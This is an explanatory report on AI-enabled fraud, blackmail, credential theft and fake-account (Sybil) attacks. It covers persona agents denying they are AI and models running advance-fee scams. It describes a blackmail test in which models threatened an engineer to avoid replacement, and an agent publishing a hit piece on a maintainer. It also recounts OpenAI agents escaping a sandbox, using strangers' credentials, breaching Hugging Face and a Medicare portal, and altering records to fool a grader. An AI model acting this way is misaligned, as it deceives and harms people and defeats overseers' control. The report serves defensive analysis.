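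On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about ten (46%) did so for the agent and about four (18%) for the human. Participants also rated the agent higher than the human on overall trust (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference). On two of the narrower scales, reliability and trust in online communication, the difference could have been due to chance.

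The headline result has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the agent recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also doing this as part of their regular jobs, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of a worker in a scam compound. Recommending a free app is also a much smaller request than asking for someone's savings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can keep up a false persona for a week than that it would outperform professional scammers.

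Asking the agent whether it was an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues asked three models playing the persona five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times each, and every model denied it every time. One participant had asked during the week and believed the agent's reply that it was typing between work projects. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the participant said afterwards.

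Filters that look for harmful text also failed to detect romance scams. In 250 invented romance-scam conversations, three widely used filters flagged only innocent remarks. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of tax scams, where the fraudster makes threats, whereas a romance scammer sends friendly messages, such as asking how the victim's day was.

The syndicates have a strong incentive to automate this stage, since in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but make contact and build trust. All 34 of the later interviewees said that workers used ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them or draft replies, usually by copying and pasting. None described a scam that ran without people. The main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper at the time than paying for the models.

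### Making the demand and collecting

More recent figures suggest that cost does little to prevent short scams. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models on a common fraud in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The model's instructions, which did not use the word "scam", were to get the buyer to send $70, or half up front if the buyer hesitated. A second copy of the same model played the buyer. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended in payment. Running both sides cost at most $18 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

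Squire tested whether models would run the scam, not how well they would do against real people, who may be less trusting than the simulated buyers. Most models ran it, but Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus usually changed the terms so that the buyer paid on delivery. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its own reasoning or messages and took the money anyway. In one of these, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver".

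The buyers differed only in what it took to make them pay.

| Buyer | Condition for paying | Paid, when the seller played its part |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 89% |
| Progressive | Prompt delivery and consistent terms | 87% |
| Cautious | Something to reduce the risk, such as paying half now | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a findable person, such as a full name or phone number | 21% |

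Buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity were much better protected than those who wanted better terms. But they could not verify the identity they were given, because the chat was their only channel. Kimi, a Chinese model, invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

Squire's experiment covered only the conversation. A real fraudster also needs a marketplace account, a listing and an account that can receive the money, and these are harder to fake than a phone number. The romance scams also involve more than conversation. The syndicates hand each victim to a senior specialist for the investment stage. The specialist shows the victim a fake trading site, which costs a little over $200 to buy, and often lets them withdraw some early "profits". Larger investments follow, then invented fees, and other staff launder the proceeds. The insiders thought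 the investment stage too important to leave to software. Their judgement reflects the risk of losing a victim after weeks of preparation, and the syndicates could change their minds as models improve.

A payment also gives an outsider the chance to intervene. One volunteer who clicked on an email in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them that his bank had recently stopped him from losing money in a real scam by declining the transaction.

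Official statistics measure the size of the fraud problem but do not separate AI-assisted fraud from the rest. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 for each of just over 147,000 victims. They also cite the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which found that reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. That comparison starts almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

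### Threats

An agent that manages someone's email may have both things a blackmailer needs, a damaging fact and a way to reach the victim. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail someone without being asked to. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. In most runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

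Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers left the model only two options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer, and in the case of Claude Opus 4 they also encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its choice. A real agent could complain to a manager or ask for the decision to be reviewed. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often working agents blackmail people. They do show that models from competing companies would make such a threat on their own initiative, which few people would have taken for granted.

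Later results are much lower. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a simplified version of the scenario in which the model wrote a single email reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced blackmail or other coercion in 41.5% of 200 runs, and in 19% when the instructions described a relationship of trust. Grok 4 never exceeded 7.5%, and GPT-4o stayed at zero. Claude Opus 4, which had blackmailed in 96% of Anthropic's runs, used blackmail or other coercion in no more than 3%. Developers may have added safeguards since, but such a large drop in the same model also suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the test setup.

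Anthropic has since changed its training, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A model can pass a test because its training included the answers, so the details of the training matter. When Anthropic trained a model on good behaviour in very similar scenarios, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to 3% when the examples also included reasoning about values. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

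This is encouraging, although Anthropic says that its methods cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own. The evidence also covers only one company's models. A human blackmailer can choose the model most likely to comply, supply the damaging fact and write the instructions.

The threat to the engineer, like Ruth's £140 ticket, would pass any identity check, because the agent is the company's own.

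### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a short note on Shambaugh's blog post of the same name, explains that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an article it had published about him. In the article of about 1,100 words, it accused him of prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code.

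Shambaugh had ordinary reasons for his decision. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task for beginners to practise on. Writing it up had taken him longer than the fix itself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

The agent's article persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated in his second post on the affair that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its article. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never written, so two separate AI systems had put false statements about him on the public record within days. The site admitted that its reporter had used AI to produce the quotations and withdrew its report.

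The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent working continuously and stores its personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. Shambaugh found from GitHub's records that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours into that period. No person works like that, so this is good evidence that software was posting. The operator could still have ordered the attack in a short message.

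Six days after the attack, the operator came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh published in his fourth post. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. (One line says they "did tell it what to say", but the context suggests they meant "did not".) When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running.

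The operator also released the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions not to back down, not to let anyone intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

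Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. Outsiders have seen only the agent's public activity on GitHub, not the rest of the logs, and the statement came from someone with an obvious interest in appearing uninvolved.

He argues that the answer makes little difference, since either way such harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is true for the person attacked, but the answer matters more for prevention. If Shambaugh had known where to send a complaint, a careless operator might have stopped the agent after receiving one, while a malicious operator would have ignored it or started again under another name.

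### What the recipient can check

Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an agent, so he did not have to worry about physical danger, as he might have with an angry rant from an obsessive human. But knowing this did not prevent the article or stop people from believing it. He would have learned nothing new from a label marking the account as an agent. He needed a way to reach the person responsible, and he has since called for rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator.

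Fraud victims have a different problem, because they do not know what they are dealing with. Heiding and Lermen argue that filters cannot solve it, since a fraudulent message may have the same wording as an honest one. They recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message, and identity checks on people who register web domains. Proof of the sender would help when a fraudster poses as someone the victim already knows. If Ruth's bank signed all its emails and her email program checked the signatures, she could spot a forgery. Proof of the caller would also help her spot a faked call in her brother's voice, though she can already check such a call by hanging up and ringing his usual number.

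The man with the cryptocurrency uses a fictional persona, so there is no real person to check his messages against, and a valid signature would prove only that they all came from the same account. Requiring proof that a person holds each account would obstruct an operator who runs thousands of personas with no staff. It would do less to stop a syndicate that has hundreds of workers and already buys identities. The human partners in the WhatsApp study would have passed such a check honestly, and they still persuaded 18% of the participants to install an app.

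Squire's guarded buyer was right to ask for someone who could be found, but an unverified name and number can do more harm than good because they reassure the buyer. A marketplace that had checked the seller's legal name could identify the seller more reliably. The buyer could also manage without knowing who the seller was by refusing to pay until the furniture arrived. Claude Sonnet, GPT and Claude Opus agreed to this in 85 of their 90 conversations with the guarded buyer, who would then have lost nothing if the seller did not exist.

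## Intrusions using stolen or exposed credentials

Someone with a working password, unlike a fraudster, doesn't have to persuade anybody. Suppose Ruth writes a short program that fetches reports from her employer's online file storage. The program needs a key to log in, so she pastes one into the code. A year later she publishes the code to help a friend, forgetting that the key is still in it. Anyone who finds the key can now read the reports, and in the storage company's records this will just look like more activity by Ruth's program.

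Like a login cookie, the key is a bearer credential, so it works for anyone who has it. An outsider who uses it looks like an insider, and many defences are much weaker against insiders. For example, a firewall that blocks unknown visitors may not stop someone who has logged in. An intruder with one key also tends to find others, because a company's internal programs hold credentials for the databases and machines they use.

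Criminals collected leaked keys long before AI agents existed. Finding the useful ones takes patience, because many have expired or open nothing of interest, and someone has to test each one to learn what it opens. An agent can do this around the clock, with many copies running at once. After agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wrote that they bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test", as Fortune (2026) reported.

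### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents exploited flaws in the software around them to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks, and went there to get them.

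Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

Agents also shared credentials on the message board. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had permission to publish on the platform, then posted the credentials for other agents to use. Unlike bank customers who lend an agent their passwords, these users had not agreed to let agents use their credentials.

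The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service, on 11 July. They got in through flaws in the software that processes datasets, then relied heavily on credentials they found inside. These credentials gave them access to cloud accounts, code repositories and the staff messaging platform. One let them connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past protections around its source code. Within 13 hours of first running code on a single server, they had administrative access to several groups of machines.

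The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data, including material from a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets that its customers download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

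Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. The recovered activity lasted four and a half days, and the agents spent two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Some coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, gives two and a half days for the whole campaign, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face has corrected its wording.

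In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were exposed on the internet. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI added that agents in other evaluations had entered "a few" more accounts.

The technical report describes the relay as a customer's application that ran on Modal, a cloud computing service, and "did not require authentication". The agent took it over by exploiting a flaw. If this is the same relay as in the July statement, exposed credentials opened only three of the four accounts.

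OpenAI's agents had used strangers' credentials before the July break-in. In May, during a training run, an agent could not find a protein database file it needed. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched there using a token that a user had left exposed. Later that month, agents in another research project found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the second episode to the July break-in, but both episodes suggest that its agents treat credentials they find as theirs to use, even outside hacking exercises.

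### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. It had worked out that an AI system was responsible, but not which model or whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data.

Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity in their own research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in one of the outside accounts, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that the two companies were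 investigating the same incident.

By then, 11 days had passed since the first action that Hugging Face recovered. The delay shows how hard it can be to trace an agent, even when its operator is willing to help. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

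OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents moving through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents then broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

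Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them read the log of the attack, but the hosted models they tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models. If it had done so before the attack, the investigators might not have needed to switch.

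### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many headlines called the agents rogue. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, though it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant that the model went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

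Neither man thought that the agents meant Hugging Face any harm, so their disagreement is about how much the instruction covered. OpenAI's technical report, which came out after both had spoken, supports Hobbhahn. The agents' job was to find and exploit the weaknesses themselves, and they went looking for the answers. Some also tried to erase or alter their records so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating. It is hard to describe that as doing what they were asked. (OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.)

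Woodward's view does fit the evidence of how much OpenAI's own choices contributed. The company had set tasks that may have had no solution and let the agents work on them for a very long time. During earlier training, it had also unintentionally rewarded models for breaking out of bounds to finish a task. In tests after the incident, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally run with.

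Two other experts whom Stokel-Walker interviewed focused on these choices. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the agents did not appear to have been well contained or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, called the testing itself "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to disconnect it completely from the outside world. "Rogue" is a reasonable word for what the agents did, as long as it does not imply that the company running them had no part in it.

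### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It was also a research model without the usual safeguards, but its task, researching medical spending, had nothing to do with hacking.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a flaw in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The flaw made the server carry out the agent's instructions "without a private account or password", as OpenAI later put it. The agent read parts of the site's internal files, created a small test file on the server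 and retrieved unpublished data.

The direct harm was slight. The figures were totals, not patients' records, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken credentials or kept a way back in. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the site's security to a fence that was not particularly high, but was concerned that the agent had climbed it when nobody had asked it to. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

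The government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. The agency's staff read the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents rapidly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. One suggested offence would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by its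 model. That would address one difficulty in this case, that no human appears to have intended the break-in.

### Wallets, hospital beds and a dashboard

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its agents after the Hugging Face attack. The six it published in September included misuse of credentials, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). By 16 October it had published 19, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several that affected outsiders.

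In one incident, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete its task. Its testers had not given it any money, but it found publicly exposed access to someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and paid from that. The model had first questioned whether it had permission, but then reasoned that the "funds could be stolen anytime", and later that their owner had effectively abandoned them. The risk that someone else might steal the funds did not entitle the model to spend them. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

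In another case, a government website refused an agent's request for hospital data. The agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Again, in its reasoning, it questioned several times whether this was ethical before it went ahead. The automated grader, another AI model, did not consistently object and marked some of the resulting answers correct. That is worrying because grades can shape how a model behaves in future.

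OpenAI rated the hospital case critical, along with one in which a model looking up public data for a dashboard got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. None of these tasks required a break-in. The agents met obstacles during ordinary research and got past them in ways their operator had not authorised.

### Counting incidents

The number of such incidents depends heavily on what is counted. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives the largest figure, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published six cases in its new series, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The two figures are compatible, and the larger one does not imply tens of thousands of victims, because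 a case under investigation may turn out to be an agent that broke a rule inside a test and affected nobody else.

Published lists have the opposite weakness, because they include only cases that someone has noticed and chosen to describe. OpenAI added four cases in October. All four happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found 12 more websites that OpenAI's escaped agents had reached. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

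Differences in how much companies disclose also distort the lists. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that an AI agent found by searching public documents. Of these, 21 come from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three come from OpenAI. The list could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

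The size of even a single event depends on what you count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, 41 servers or 17,600 actions. Knowing how the agents got in is more useful for judging defences than any of these counts.

### Attacks that someone ordered

OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems to finish a task, and their operator wanted them to stop once it found out. In other cases, the operator chooses whom to attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

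According to Anthropic, the agent did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The agent looked for weaknesses, collected usernames and passwords, used them to get further in and sorted the data it took. The spies had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defences. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the organisations affected.

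Some security researchers doubted that the agent had acted so independently, and Anthropic had released little technical evidence that would let them check. Anthropic's report also says that Claude sometimes gave the spies credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its results. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 tested credentials themselves before passing them on.

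A year after Anthropic's report, spies were no longer the only people using such methods. On 24 November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC did not consider them novel. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

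On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

An operator's intention strongly affects what happens after an attack. OpenAI shut down its agents, helped the victim investigate and published a long report, whereas a criminal whose agent loses access will start it again with another key. But the two kinds of intrusion look much the same at the server when the agent gets in, so a defence that keeps out a criminal's agent should also keep out a research agent that has gone too far.

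### What stronger authentication would have stopped

Services commonly strengthen a login by asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This works well for people, but programs have to log in when nobody is there to type the code, so they generally use only a key. A service can protect these keys by making them expire within minutes or by tying each one to a particular machine. If the storage company had tied Ruth's key to her office computer, a stranger could not have used the copy in her published code. Services can also search public code for leaked keys and cancel them before anyone else finds them.

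| Break-in | Means of entry | Would stronger authentication have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on other services, July 2026 | Mostly credentials exposed in public | Probably, except for the relay that had no login |
| First entry to Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in software that processes datasets | No |
| Spread through Hugging Face | Credentials found on its servers, and further flaws | In part |
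| Medicare portal | Flaw in a public website | No |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Access details found in public | Yes, if each payment had needed a second approval |
| Hospital-bed data | Access controls that the agent bypassed | Probably not |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Software flaws and collected passwords | In part |

Stronger authentication would most clearly have helped protect the accounts on other services. Their owners had made a common mistake, which would have been harmless if their keys had expired quickly or worked on only one machine.

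Cancelling the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials might not have prevented the attack. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset, so the agents could probably have registered their own account and exploited the same flaws. The Medicare agent did not need an account. Services Australia could have put the whole portal behind a login, but researchers use it because it is open to the public. The agency has instead closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

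Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, stronger authentication would have stopped only some of their actions. Tying the network credential to an approved machine should have stopped them from using it to connect an outside computer. It would not have stopped commands that they ran from Hugging Face's own servers, because the credentials were supposed to work there. The agents also obtained material that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens. This allowed them to forge a token that would pass signature checks, and they used it to download a private file from a user's account.

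Limiting what each credential could do sometimes worked better. One GPT-5.6 agent took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server and used them to read information about that server. When it tried to read secrets from the wider system, Hugging Face's software blocked the request because the credentials, though valid, lacked that permission.

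## One operator behind many accounts

Limiting what each credential can do only works if an attacker cannot easily get more credentials. Suppose a rail company tries to stop ticket touts by allowing each customer one cheap Friday seat to York. A tout tells his agent to open 200 accounts under 200 names and buy a seat with each. The company meant the limit to apply to each person, but it can only count accounts, so all 200 purchases go through.

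In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many separate parties to gain influence or evade a limit. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, and refers to a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The method can rig an online poll, fill a restaurant's page with reviews or make a rare opinion look common.

### What Douceur proved

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another with no company in charge. Such a network protects a file by keeping copies on several machines, so that one dishonest machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if a single machine poses as all of the copy-holders. He therefore asked how a member who sees only messages could tell whether two identities belonged to different parties.

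He assumed conditions that favour the defender: every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and nobody has the computing power to break standard encryption. But no authority vouches for anyone. Under these conditions, two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one.

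Douceur proved that tests of this kind have severe limits. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 1,000 times that member's resources can pass it 1,000 times. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve puzzles one after another, registering an account after each, and collect any number of accounts.

Asking members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who controls three accepted accounts can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can succeed if members run their tests at different times. He presents one false identity to three members, another to the next three, and so on. In a network of 9,000 honest members, this gives him 3,000 identities, each vouched for by three honest members.

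Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all parties have nearly equal resources and the whole network tests everyone at once, which no large system can arrange. Some attacks are still not worth attempting, because solving a puzzle takes resources and some systems can tolerate a certain number of false identities.

A system can rely on an authority that nobody thinks of as one. Some networks identified machines by their internet addresses, and Douceur pointed out that they were relying on the organisation that allocates addresses. Websites that text a code to each new customer similarly rely on phone companies. But a phone company that sells a thousand SIM cards to one customer is not certifying that each number belongs to a different person. The text message therefore mainly makes each account cost money to open.

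### What a fake account costs

Whether that price deters anyone depends on what the account is worth. Let *v* be the value of one account to the attacker, *c* the cost of creating and keeping it, and *F* the fixed costs, such as writing the software. An attack with *N* accounts pays when

*N* × *v* > *N* × *c* + *F*

If *v* is greater than *c*, the attacker needs more than *F* / (*v* − *c*) accounts to make a profit. If each account costs more than it brings in, the attacker can't profit with any number of accounts.

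*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of passing a text-message check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Sellers run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers, and charge customers for receiving a code on their behalf. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices are higher in Japan and Australia because SIM cards there cost more and require photo ID. Prices also vary by platform. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but $0.08 for X.

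The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* cites a NATO research centre's finding that €10 could buy 200 fake comments, or about 5 cents each. Suppose an operator sells comments at that price, and each account earns $2 by posting 40 of them before the platform blocks it. The tout makes $40 from each account by reselling a cheap seat. Assume that both spend $1,000 on software, plus 50 cents per account on internet connections and model calls. Those costs and the tout's profit are invented, but the verification prices are real.

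| Country of the phone number | Average price of verification | Accounts the comment seller needs to make a profit | Accounts the tout needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 715 | 26 |
| United States | $0.26 | 807 | 26 |
| Australia | $3.24 | No number is enough | 28 |
| Japan | $4.93 | No number is enough | 29 |

Paying Japanese prices for accounts would put the comment seller out of business but hardly affect the tout. To stop the tout, the rail company would have to make each extra account cost about $40 or refuse to open it. Personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real and distinct person, are meant to let companies refuse extra accounts.

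Buying a verified number does not guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to register US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If the comment seller had to pay for every attempt and only 21% worked, each US account would cost $1.24 to verify, and he would need 3,819 accounts instead of 807 to make a profit. A platform can therefore deter some attackers by making more registrations fail, without identifying its users.

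The index records prices but does not identify buyers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They think political campaigns were buying local numbers because users of the two messaging apps can see which country a number comes from. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. One seller, SMSPVA, told The Jerusalem Post that it operates legally and that its customers include software testers and people protecting their privacy.

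The formula is also less useful when the attacker does not want money. A government that hopes to influence a foreign election can spend $3,000 on a thousand WhatsApp accounts without expecting to earn any of it back.

### Free accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous within days in January 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the activity there "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents.

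In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz disclosed that anyone could read and alter Moltbook's database, which listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how fast an owner could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending a simple web request.

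Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio alone cannot show this, because 88 agents per owner is an average and a few owners may have held most of the agents. The count of 17,000 owners may also overstate the number of people, because the owner records contained email addresses and X handles, and one person can have several of each.

Registering accounts on Moltbook was very easy, so the number of accounts was a poor guide to how many parties were taking part. The exposed database also contained every agent's secret key, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. Moltbook fixed the exposure within hours of Wiz's first message.

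### What agents change

Operators of fake accounts used to choose between bots, which could repeat a slogan thousands of times but were given away by the repetition, and human writers, who were more plausible but could each manage only a limited number of accounts. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns, describes how groups of agents can now keep stable, ordinary-looking identities while working towards a shared goal. An agent can give each account a job, a home town and a writing style, remember what the account has said, and answer strangers in character.

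In the formula, this lowers *c* for a convincing account, because the operator pays for model calls instead of a writer's time. It may also raise *v*, because an account that can hold a conversation can do more than add to a total. Operators can still pay people for follows, as some did on RentAHuman.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of detection methods, describes checks for bad grammar or simple repetition as obsolete. Newer methods look at more than one message. For example, a sudden change in an account's writing style can mean that its owner has sold or automated it. Other detectors find clusters of fake accounts by analysing both what accounts write and who follows whom.

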